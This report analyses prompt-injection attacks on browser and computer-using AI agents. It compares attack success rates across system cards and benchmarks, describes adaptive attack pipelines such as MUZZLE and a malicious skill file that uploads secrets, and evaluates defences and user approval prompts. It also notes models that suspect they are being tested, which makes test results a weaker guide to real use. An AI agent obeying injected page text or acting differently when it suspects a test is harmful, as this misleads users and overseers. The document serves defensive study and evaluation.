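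*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) cites a later Anthropic document that puts the attack success rate for Sonnet 4.5 at 49.36%. The model was the same, so the measurement must have changed. The earlier figure is the share of attacks that succeeded. The later one is the share of scenarios, and an attacker who gets many tries at a scenario presumably needs to succeed only once for it to count. If an attacker made 100 attempts at each of ten scenarios and succeeded once in each of five scenarios, the success rate would be 0.5% by attempt but 50% by scenario. Anthropic may also have made the attacks stronger between the two tests.

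Attack success rates also depend on the kind of work the agent is doing, so a developer could truthfully advertise different rates for the same model. The technology news site VentureBeat compared results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface by looking at a screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

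Reported success rates also depend on what testers count as a success. Saban points out that a widely cited rate of 58.3%, from an academic test called WASP, counts agents that took an intermediate step towards the attacker's goal. Only 0 to 17% of attacks, depending on the model, achieved that goal.

An agent can have a low attack success rate simply because it is incompetent. In Saban's own tests, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o completed none of the longer tasks even without an attack, because it kept clicking in the same place. If an agent can't fill in a form, an attacker can't make it fill one in. A low rate therefore means little unless the testers also report how often the agent completes ordinary tasks.

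### The newest system cards

AI developers publish many of these results in system cards, which describe their tests of new models. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 31.5% before safeguards. VentureBeat describes this as the rate per attempt across 129 browser environments, with an attacker that adapted in real time. Anthropic also ran a week-long bug bounty in which outside testers attacked the model.

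For the next model, Claude Opus 5, the rate without safeguards was 3.7%. With a set of safeguards called auto mode, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that auto mode checks what Claude reads for signs of injection and uses a separate classifier to review risky actions before Claude takes them. Anthropic says resistance to injection is the area of agent safety where Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8.

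The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* claims more in its title than the data support. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.8% (95% confidence interval). However, Anthropic chose the scenarios, so they were not a random sample, and it also supplied the attacker. The result applies only where auto mode's safeguards are running. The fall from 31.5% to 3.7% between successive models is still a large improvement, assuming Anthropic used the same attacker both times.

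In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), the model did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) makes the slightly stronger claim that the model is more resistant than Opus 5.

The card also includes tests of the models as agents, run without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. In these tests, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The requests came from the supposed user, so they don't count as prompt injection. But in attacks such as ShadowPrompt and BragJack, the attacker's command also reaches the assistant as a request from the user, so a model's score against instructions hidden in web text gives little indication of how it would respond.

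Anthropic's cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 followed in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it resisted adaptive attackers about as well as the company's larger models in coding and computer use. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, mostly when it had to operate a graphical interface.

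OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-5.5, which it has since followed with GPT-5.6. It reported a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, where higher is better, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. VentureBeat says the test used known attacks on a single surface. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Opus 5 without safeguards also had a 3.7% rate, but the figures aren't comparable because the two models faced different attacks in different settings. In its card for Gemini 3, Google said it works to reduce prompt injection but gave no success rate.

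Gray Swan's benchmark allows a fairer comparison because it tests each model against the same 1,130 attacks, in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. After 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these rates are for models, and people using ChatGPT or Claude also depend on the safeguards each company puts around its model.

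### One attempt or a hundred

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The chance rises to about 50% after 69 attempts and about 63% (1 − 0.99^100) after 100.

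Some published tests report both the success rate on the first attempt and the total after more attempts, so they can be used to check this formula. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column gives the formula's prediction, based on the rate for one attempt.

| Test | One attempt | Measured after more attempts | Predicted if independent |
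|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The formula is close for ten attempts but badly wrong for a hundred, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the average success rate is 1%, but only one task in ten can be attacked at all, and each attempt on that task succeeds 10% of the time. At least one of a hundred attempts will almost certainly succeed on that task, and none will succeed on the other nine. Averaged over all ten tasks, the attacker's chance of success is about 10%, whereas the formula gives 63%.

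This is somewhat reassuring for users whose tasks are among the hard ones, but nobody can tell in advance which tasks those are. Safeguards are also less effective against a persistent attacker. In the graphical tests of Opus 4.6, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1% with safeguards.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. And because millions of people use the same model, a text that works on one person's agent will probably work on many other people's.

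If a million agents read a malicious page and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is 10,000, whether or not the agents respond independently. If they do, the actual number will be close to 10,000 each time. If they all respond alike, there is a 1% chance of a million victims and a 99% chance of none. A company deciding whether a 1% rate is acceptable should care about the difference between a steady stream of fraud and a rare disaster.

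### Attackers who adapt

Developers can train a model on the attacks in a fixed test set, or on similar ones. A low attack success rate on that set may then show only that the model resists attacks like those it was trained on.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are users' own attempts to get around a model's rules. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests may have been carried out honestly, but the attackers in them didn't know what defences they faced.

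Adaptive attacks are harder to run on a browser agent, because the attacker has to choose where on which page to put the text as well as what to write. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, automated the whole process. MUZZLE is a group of AI agents that attack another agent inside an artificial set of connected websites:

1. MUZZLE runs the victim agent on an ordinary task and records the pages it sees, its actions and its exchanges with the language model. It also has the agent carry out the attacker's goal openly, to learn which steps that takes.
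2. It ranks the parts of each page by how much attention the agent pays to them and how easily an outsider could write there.
3. It puts a placeholder in the most promising spot and runs the task again. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to write a malicious text that fits, and revises the text until it seems to work.
4. It runs the full task with the finished text in place, and another model judges whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. If not, MUZZLE works out what went wrong and tries another text or another spot.

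On a hotel site, such a system might find that the agent always reads the cancellation terms and skips the advertisements, which an attacker with only a fixed list of texts would not know.

MUZZLE found 44 attacks on four web applications, using ten attacker goals and three language models. Three of the attacks crossed from one application to another, and another was a phishing scheme designed for an agent instead of a person. The total counts only the attacks that one system found, and a longer search might have found more, so it can't be compared with the success rates in a system card.

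The method assumes that the attacker can watch the traffic between an agent and its model while developing the attack. Someone could do this with an agent on their own computer, but it would be harder with one that runs entirely on a provider's servers. To use the finished attack, the attacker needs only an ordinary account that can post a comment or send a message.

### Old attacks on newer models

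Saban, a researcher at the AI testing company Patronus AI, asked whether the high attack success rates in earlier research still apply. His benchmark, published in June 2026, contains 793 episodes on eight artificial websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service. He wrote his own versions of earlier attacks by hand, working from their descriptions.

No attack succeeded in the 140 episodes Saban counted with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. He calculates that the true rate for attacks like these could be as high as 2.6%. He excluded a banking task because the correct balance had changed during the experiment. Two attacks succeeded in that task, both by getting the agent to stop early, and including it makes the result 2 in 158.

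Only those 158 of the 793 episodes involve the two newer models. Another 564 are short, single-step tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. About 6.5% of attacks in these tests succeeded, all by persuading the agent that its task was already finished. The benchmark's size therefore makes the main finding look better supported than it is.

One of Saban's experiments suggests that the resistance comes from the models' training. He gave Sonnet 4.6 four system prompts, one of which told it to follow any instructions on the page. The attacks failed under all four.

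Saban also tried an automated attacker that adds random strings to the malicious text and keeps whichever work best. It failed in all 100 episodes. But it had only five tries at each combination of task and text, and its only feedback was whether an attack succeeded. Since none did, it was in effect guessing at random. Saban says that stronger automated attackers might well succeed.

The same two models were far more vulnerable as coding agents. Saban gave them skill files with a harmful step added. The most effective file was a long checklist of routine work that included a script to upload the project's secret settings. Sonnet 4.6 carried out the harmful step in all 40 runs with this file and in none of the 80 runs with the other two kinds of file, for an average of 33.3%. Testing only those other two kinds would have made the model look safe. For GPT-5.4, the most effective file worked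 in 79 of 100 runs.

Saban concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly against attacks on web pages, where researchers have tested them most. This is plausible, but the comparison is less direct than he suggests. A skill file, unlike a guest review, is supposed to give the agent instructions, so it makes more sense for a model to follow it. He also used a language model to judge success in the coding tests but fixed checks in the browser tests.

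He then audited six earlier papers with high success rates:

| Paper | Reported success rate | Saban's handwritten version on newer models |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 98% on GPT-4o, 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 of 40, tested together with WASP and TRAP |
| WASP | 58.3%, for intermediate steps | Same 40 episodes |
| TRAP | 25% on average across six models, 13% on GPT-5 | Same 40 episodes |
| RedTeamCUA | 42.9% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested |
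| MUZZLE | No single rate | 0 of 2 |
| Pop-up attacks | 86% on GPT-4o | 1 of 30 |

By Saban's count, four of the six combined a retired model with attack texts that the researchers never released, so nobody can now repeat the experiment exactly. This is a good reason not to quote a figure such as 98% as the current risk, but it doesn't show that the attacks have stopped working. RL-Hammer trained a model to produce strange, unnatural text that safety training might miss. Saban's imitations are readable, so they lack the strangeness that probably made the originals effective. His result of 0 successes out of 2 is also a very weak test of MUZZLE, whose strength is revising its attacks. The audit lists MUZZLE's attack texts as unreleased, though Syros and colleagues have published the code that generates them.

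In another small test, the agent saw each page as an image, and malicious text in the page's content led it to attempt the harmful action in 5 of 20 episodes. Login pages on the artificial sites stopped most of these attempts, but a user's own browser might already be signed in.

### Injections on the live web

The risk to a user also depends on how often an agent encounters an attack. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described injections on real websites, including one meant to trick an AI ad-screening system into approving a scam. Google reported in April that many of the instructions it found in a large archive of public web pages were pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries or requests for AI systems to stay away. A minority were malicious, and those were mostly crude.

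Surveys like these find text on pages but can't show whether an agent obeyed it, and neither company confirmed that anyone had lost money or data. The surveys also miss attacks through private channels, because an archive of public pages would not contain the emails and calendar invitations that began many of Zenity's demonstrations.

To see how the two rates combine, suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 100,000 pages an agent reads contains an attack that could affect it, and that 1% of these attacks succeed. The agent then suffers one successful attack for every ten million pages. If it reads 50 pages a day, its user has about a 0.18% chance of being a victim within a year. A single user could reasonably accept that risk, but a million such users would include about 1,800 victims, which would be a serious problem for the company.

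The first of those rates could also change quickly. Attackers have little reason to plant injections while few people use agents in signed-in browsers, but they have more reason as use grows.

### A copy of the web for testing

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, published in November 2026, describes the artificial web that the company built to test auto browse in Chrome. Google can't safely test an experimental agent on real shops and mailboxes thousands of times a day, because the agent could place orders or delete messages. Real sites would also change between tests.

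The agent runs in a sandboxed copy of Chrome and opens what looks like a normal address, such as YouTube's. A proxy intercepts the request and returns an artificial site. Chrome would normally block this as an attack on the connection, so Google installs its own certificate authority in the test browser, and the proxy uses it to issue a certificate for each site. Every test starts from the same state.

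AI agents build most of this web. A person describes what a user should be able to do on a site, such as fill a basket and use a discount code. One agent writes a specification, another writes the code, and others click through the site and report bugs. Because Google controls the pages, it can put a malicious instruction in the text, an image or the labels that screen readers use, at any step of a task.

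Engineers can use such a system to run the same attack before and after changing the agent and see whether the change helped. They can also test attacks that would be too dangerous on a real account. But they can't use it to measure how common attacks are on the real web, and its attacks are limited to what the people and programs writing them can come up with. Sites built by AI may also lack some of the clutter and odd design of real ones.

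Google took care to keep the agent from noticing that it was being tested. In earlier test designs, odd web addresses or half-finished sites had made this obvious. An agent that suspects a test may behave differently, and if it becomes more careful, the measured attack success rate will be too low.

Tests may be becoming a less reliable guide to how models behave in real use. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also relies on reviews of internal transcripts and tests by outside groups.

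## Which technical defences limit the damage?

Some defences make an agent less likely to follow an attacker's instructions. Developers can train the model to ignore them, or run a detector that checks each page for them. Other defences restrict what the agent can do if it is hijacked anyway. Lockdown Mode and egress allowlists, for example, restrict outgoing data.

A hostile product review is a useful test of both. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop page that offers earbuds for £79. The page shows the last digits of the user's saved card and a customer review that tells the agent to email a stranger. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy earbuds for under £80, the browser is signed in to the shop and a mailbox, and the review asks for the user's delivery address.

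### Training the model

Google trains Gemini on known attacks and tells it to prioritise the user's instructions over a page's text, but Parker still calls the model that plans Chrome's actions inherently vulnerable. A well-trained model would ignore the instructions in the review and buy the earbuds, but its training does not stop the email if it follows them.

Current models resist most of the attacks already on the web, but do much worse against an attacker who keeps trying. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks with malicious text in the pages. The original texts achieved the attacker's goal in 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. An automated attacker then rewrote each failed text, with up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 30.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% for GPT-5.5 and at least 78.8% for the other five models. When the attacker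 wanted the agent to change something in an application, rather than just give a false answer, the rate for Sonnet 5 was 7.9%.

### Detectors and BrowseSafe++

A detector scans a page and estimates whether it contains an injection. Chrome runs one on every page the agent processes and blocks actions based on flagged content.

BrowseSafe++, published in October 2026, is a large collection of pages for training and testing detectors. Several of its authors work at Perplexity. Most of the material comes from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier and a list of text patterns picked out about 1.15 million candidates. After removing duplicates, the researchers had three language models vote twice on each page and kept the pages with at least four of the six votes, about 58,000. They replaced names and other private details but left the injections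 unchanged.

Each attacked page has a clean copy that is identical except for the injection. If the attacked and clean pages came from different sources, a detector trained on them might learn to tell the sources apart instead of recognising injections. The final collection has 38,675 pairs, of which 32,187 contain injections from the live web and the rest come from an earlier version.

The selection of injections probably makes detectors look better than they are. The collection includes an injection from the live web only if a classifier or a text pattern had flagged its page and at least two of the language models had then recognised it. The test therefore leaves out attacks that all these tools miss.

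The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pages that really contain an injection) and recall (the share of attacked pages that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives each detector's F1 score (0 to 100) and the share of clean pages it wrongly flagged. HTML is the code of a web page, and Markdown is a simpler text format that many agents read instead.

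| Detector | F1, HTML | False alarms, HTML | F1, Markdown | False alarms, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 1.4% | 93.3 | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 14.3% | 91.3 | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 21.0% | 89.0 | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 | 25.3% | 89.5 | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 4.0% | 84.9 | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 66.9% | 71.8 | 68.7% |

Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model, on part of their own data. Checking 1,000 pages with it costs about $0.18, compared with $19 to $181 for the large general models. For each attacked page x⁺ and clean copy x⁻, the model produces scores f(x⁺) and f(x⁻). Training minimises

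½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalises the model for misclassifying either page. The last term, weighted by λ, adds a penalty that grows when the attacked page's score does not exceed its clean copy's by a margin m. Since the pages are otherwise identical, the model can reduce this penalty only by responding to the injection.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. An agent that reads 50 HTML pages a day would get about two every three days from BrowseSafe-Guard and seven a day from GPT-6 Astra. If one page in 100,000 contained a real attack, the invented rate used earlier, BrowseSafe-Guard would raise about 1,350 false alarms for every real attack.

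The page format affects which attacks a detector finds, even though every version contains the full injection. In Markdown, detectors caught 4.2 percentage points fewer of the attacks that openly tell the agent to ignore its instructions. For three subtler types of attack, including text that tries to change the agent's preferences, the drop was 13.7 to 15.9 points. Some models did much worse on screenshots: GPT-5.4 nano scored 78.4 on its best text format but 37.5 on screenshots, while a version of BrowseSafe-Guard trained on images scored 93.3. Checking several formats helps because a detector may catch an attack in one format that it misses in another, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

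The effect of language on detection is harder to assess. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language, and most of these are English injections on pages in other languages. A block of English on a Japanese shop page might be easier to spot, but Chen and colleagues compare the detectors by format, not by language, so their results can't confirm this. About nine in ten of the injections are in English, so the scores are a weak guide to attacks in other languages.

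Models also follow injections that they can recognise. Chen and colleagues had 15 models check pages for injections and, separately, carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in the classification test. They counted even partial compliance, such as adopting a tone specified in the injection, so some of these attacks might not have caused harm. The result suggests that a separate check is worthwhile even if it uses the same model as the agent.

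To see how much such a check helps, the researchers put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked. It blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but the automated attacker adapted:

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original text | 4.0% | 1.4% |
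| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| User's task completed, no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

In the shopping example, the detector would probably catch a review that tells the agent to ignore its instructions. The agent wouldn't send the email, but it also couldn't read the product page. A dishonest seller might exploit this by posting an obvious injection under a rival's product. But a review reworded as a delivery check might get past the detector.

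Detectors may also do worse on pages unlike those in their training data. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on pages from, or modelled on, X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. The detector from the original BrowseSafe project missed 41% to 64% of the attacked pages, depending on the site. Another, WARD, missed at most 2% but flagged 26% to 47% of the clean pages. The clean pages came from the real web while the attacked ones were mostly synthetic, a mismatch that BrowseSafe++ was built to avoid.

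### A separate browser profile

Trail of Bits advises keeping the agent away from the user's existing logins. One way to do this is to run the agent in a separate browser profile, which has its own cookies and settings. Brave did this in the test version of its agent, announced in December 2025.

For the earbuds, the user would log in to the shop in the agent's profile and to their email only in their own. Even if the review completely fooled the model and the agent opened the mailbox's address, it would find a login page.

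The shop account remains exposed, including the delivery address, past orders and saved card. The review could contain an instruction to post the address in the shop's public questions section, which the agent can do without another login. Many useful tasks also need two accounts at once, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can reach both.

### Chrome's design

Google's design for auto browse, published on 8 December 2025, lets the agent work with the user's existing logins but adds several checks. Applied to the earbuds, Parker's description gives roughly this sequence:

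1. Gemini reads the product page, including the review. If the review deceives it, it proposes opening the user's mailbox.
2. A gating function decides whether the mailbox is relevant to the task. The design keeps one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The function doesn't see web content, so the review can't influence it directly. A mailbox has little to do with buying earbuds, so Chrome should refuse.
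3. If Gemini has written a web address itself, Chrome checks that it is a known public address. This is meant to stop the agent from adding private data to an address and opening it.
4. The user alignment critic, a second model built with Gemini, compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It sees only a description of the action and can approve or reject it. After a rejection, the first model receives feedback and plans again. If the failures continue, it can return control to the user.
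5. Chrome asks the user before the agent enters certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent also tries to ask before it makes a purchase, sends a message or takes another consequential action.

The review should fail at the second step, but it could get further if the user had also asked the agent to email a friend about the earbuds. The mailbox would then be relevant to the task, and the critic would have to detect that the recipient or the contents were wrong. If it didn't, the last barrier would be the user, who might not read the approval request.

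The lists of sites can't separate a shop from its reviewers, because both appear on the same site. An instruction to post the address in the shop's public questions section would therefore pass the second step. The critic's chance of catching it could depend on how much the description of the action revealed. A false claim that another pair had been recalled would be even harder to catch, because it might lead the agent to buy the attacker's preferred pair for £79, which is the kind of purchase the user requested.

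Chrome can also hide frames that come from unrelated sites, such as advertisements. But *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) points out that many outside companies add content to a page through scripts instead of frames. Chrome treats this content as the shop's own.

Google first released a simpler version of the design that kept only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. This may be why Gemini could read a frame from another site in the University of Washington's tests a few weeks later. Parker gives no attack success rates, so it's hard to know how much each check contributes. Google offers up to $20,000 for demonstrated breaches of these boundaries.

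### The debt to CaMeL

Parker credits two earlier ideas for the critic: the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, and CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind. In the dual-LLM pattern, as Zverev and colleagues explain it, a privileged model plans the task and chooses actions, while a quarantined model reads untrusted content but cannot act. The privileged model never sees that content and refers to it by a placeholder, such as "review 1".

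CaMeL combines this with information-flow control, in which ordinary software records where each piece of data came from and applies fixed rules about where it may go. In the shopping example, the privileged model would plan the purchase from the user's request alone. The quarantined model might summarise the review, but the software would store the summary under a placeholder, so the instruction to send an email would never reach the privileged model, which could send one. A false statement about the product could still distort the summary the user reads.

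Chrome adopts the dual-LLM pattern's idea of a model shielded from web content, but uses that model to check plans instead of making them. The plans come from a model that has read the page, so Chrome's agent can adapt when a shop's website unexpectedly requires a colour or a delivery date. However, a hijacked planner can keep proposing actions, and the checking model's feedback might even help it find one that passes.

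CaMeL doesn't transfer easily to a browser because it relies on identifying the source of each piece of data and what each tool does. A shop page mixes the owner's text with customers' reviews and private account details, and the same click command can open a link or delete an account. Researchers proposed several ways around these problems in 2026.

### SOPGuard: asking when data crosses sites

Wang and colleagues extend the same-origin policy to the data an agent remembers. They first tested how often agents carry private data from one site to another. In each test, an agent worked on a page with private information, such as a bank account or mailbox, and then visited a page with malicious text. The published results for ChatGPT Atlas add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs.

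The SOPGuard defence labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from. If the agent combines or rewrites data, the new text inherits the labels of all its sources. Before the agent types anything into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's site. If any label differs, it pauses and asks the user.

In the example, the delivery address has the shop's label, so SOPGuard would stop the agent from typing it into an email until the user approved. It would also ask the user to confirm before the agent copied a delivery date into a calendar.

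The difficult part is deciding which sources a new piece of text depends on. If SOPGuard attached the label of every site the agent had visited, it would prompt the user far too often, so it has the agent's own model identify the sources. Wang and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of human annotators by dividing the number of sites in both sets by the number in at least one. The average was at least 0.955 out of 1 with GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3. This is accurate, but the model that supplies the labels may also have read the attacker's text.

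In the open-source browser BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced unauthorised transfers to zero in the main tests. It made tasks take 2.1% to 5.8% longer and caused no statistically detectable loss in task completion on four benchmarks. With only five runs per setting, the tests could have missed a small loss.

SOPGuard doesn't restrict what happens within one site. The hostile review could still make the agent post the user's address in the shop's public questions section or buy the wrong earbuds. Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard against attacks within and across sites, assuming that the attacker controlled the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

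### SPIDES: tracking trust and permitted readers

SPIDES, a design that Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, follows CaMeL more closely. Website owners give parts of their pages an integrity label, which records whether the owner vouches for the content, and a list of sites that may receive it. The user decides which website owners to trust, and SPIDES treats all content from other sites as untrusted and public.

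The agent starts with trusted, public information. SPIDES hides any part of a page that would add untrusted text or narrow the list of permitted readers. On the earbuds page, the agent sees the name and price, but placeholders replace the review and the card details. The agent can ask a quarantined model to process hidden text, or it can reveal the text to itself. If it reveals the review, SPIDES marks everything the agent does from then on as possibly influenced by untrusted content.

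Two conditions determine what the agent may then do without approval:

- **Trusted action:** neither the agent's context nor the data in the action includes untrusted content.
- **Permitted flow:** the receiving site is on the list of permitted readers for all the data involved.

On a trusted site, where the user may have an account, clicking, navigating and submitting a form require the first condition. Either condition is enough for filling in a form there without submitting it, or for any interaction with an untrusted site. SPIDES asks the user about any action that fails these rules and always blocks tools that run arbitrary code.

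If the agent never reveals the review, it can buy the earbuds normally. If it reveals and obeys the review, SPIDES asks the user before the agent can open the mailbox or send the address. The agent would also need approval to click "Buy" after reading the false recall notice, so the notice can no longer lead to a purchase without the user's knowledge.

Zverev and colleagues built 28 artificial websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They again let the attacker choose the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, and agents using it completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. On three of the five models, the agent that completed the most tasks had either no defence or SOPGuard. Agents using SPIDES completed the most on the other two, partly because SPIDES hid material that sometimes made Claude refuse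 a task.

SPIDES also beat Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), which hides text written by users but doesn't track data once a quarantined model has processed it. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks succeeded against UCM.

The zero result depends partly on the user. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, and the researchers assumed that the user would always recognise an unsafe request.

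SPIDES also depends on labels that website owners would have to add and maintain. Zverev and colleagues compare this work to adding accessibility information, which many sites already do. Iqbal is less hopeful because websites have been slow to adopt even established security measures. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats anything without a label as trusted and public. If the earbuds shop hadn't labelled its reviews, the agent would see the hostile review and could send the email without approval. Leaving the shop off the trusted list would hide the review at first, but it would also make SPIDES treat the user's account details there as public.

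### Judging page elements by what they are

Iqbal's proposal, INTACT, was also published in October 2026 and works without help from website owners. It starts from a rule browsers already enforce. A button can submit a form and a link can open a page, but a paragraph can do neither, whatever text it contains. An agent breaks this rule when text in a paragraph leads it to click a button elsewhere.

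INTACT first records which company's script created or changed each element of a page. On 1,270 real home pages, the browser's usual method missed 58.7% of the elements that outside companies had created or changed. INTACT then shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a short log of earlier steps but no text from other elements. The model decides whether the task needs that element and, if so, whether to click, type or select. Ordinary software carries out the decision only if the element allows it, and asks the user before acting on anything from an outside company.

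Even if the model responds to the review by trying to send the email, the software rejects the step, because the model can act only on the review at that moment and plain text has nothing to click. The review is also left out of the model's input when it processes the "Buy" button.

INTACT leaves a gap if the shop allows links in reviews. It trusts whatever the shop itself serves, so the agent could follow a reviewer's link without asking. The agent would ask first if an outside company's script had added the reviews to the page.

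Iqbal inserted attacks into 1,091 of the real pages and told the model to obey them, to simulate an agent that had been completely fooled. A conventional agent, which reads the whole page at once, planned the attacker's step on 73.1% of the pages. INTACT's model did so on 12.8%, and the step could at most produce a request to the user. Most of these cases involved a form field or button that the attacker had added. The conventional agent copied data from elsewhere on the page into such a field in 345 of the 546 attacks that called for it, and INTACT never did.

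The main drawback is the delay. Planning a task took a median of 83 seconds and 55 calls to the model, compared with 2.5 seconds and one call for the conventional agent. Iqbal estimates that making many of the calls in parallel would cut the time to 12.5 seconds but hasn't built that version. The added expense is small, about a quarter of a cent per task.

The effect on task completion is less certain. Iqbal reports that isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks, counting a task as disrupted when a language model rated only the conventional agent's plan suitable. But the evaluating model's ratings were inconclusive for roughly a third of each agent's plans, and nobody carried the plans out. It rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the conventional agent's. A model that is given one element at a time also cannot compare prices, so INTACT could buy a named pair of earbuds but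 would struggle to find the cheapest.

INTACT would have asked for approval on only 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks. The request concerned a cookie or privacy notice on 58 of those 112.

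## Does asking the user for approval protect them?

SPIDES, SOPGuard and Google's design for Chrome all ask the user to decide when their rules can't settle a case. In the SPIDES tests, Zverev and colleagues assumed that the user would always recognise an unsafe request. In experiments, however, people approve many unsafe requests, and the prompt may leave out or misstate what they are approving.

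### What counts as consent

Suppose the agent has found a hotel in Lisbon and asks whether it may continue. The user's "yes" is meaningful consent only if they know what the agent will do next, which data it will use and on which site. They must also be able to refuse that step without losing the whole service, and to withdraw their permission later.

Weizman, whose firm found the flaws in the browsers built into coding tools, told Help Net Security that an AI tool is unusable in a project folder the user hasn't trusted. A programmer who wants to use the tool there has to accept the prompt, so accepting it is poor evidence that they trust the files.

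Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. They could not revoke Claude's access to a folder in Cowork. New sessions started without the access, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and kept it. The only remedies they found were the operating system's controls, where available, and removing the app. ChatGPT's agent mode gave them no way to set permissions for its remote browser. The agent opened Gmail there, although ChatGPT needed approval for the same access elsewhere. By November, OpenAI's documentation described such approvals for its cloud browser.

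### What each form of approval lets through

| Form of approval | What one "yes" covers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at installation | Everything the software may do, often on all sites | Any later misuse of that access |
| Per site | Whatever the agent does on that site | A harmful action on an approved site |
| Per plan | The steps the agent has listed | A harmful step that fits a vague plan |
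| Per action | One click, message or command | A harmful action that looks routine, or several harmless ones that add up to harm |
| Act without asking | Everything | Anything that the model and the automatic checks miss |

If the user approves each site separately, the agent has to ask before it opens their mailbox, but not before it posts their address on a hotel site they have already approved. A whole plan is easier for the user to judge, but "find a hotel and book it" doesn't specify whether the agent may open the mailbox to fetch a login code.

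Asking for approval before each action gives the user the most control, but each prompt covers only one step. An agent might ask to read a contract, then to summarise it, then to post the summary in a shared channel, and each request could look reasonable on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links a request to the relevant earlier steps and shows their combined consequence.

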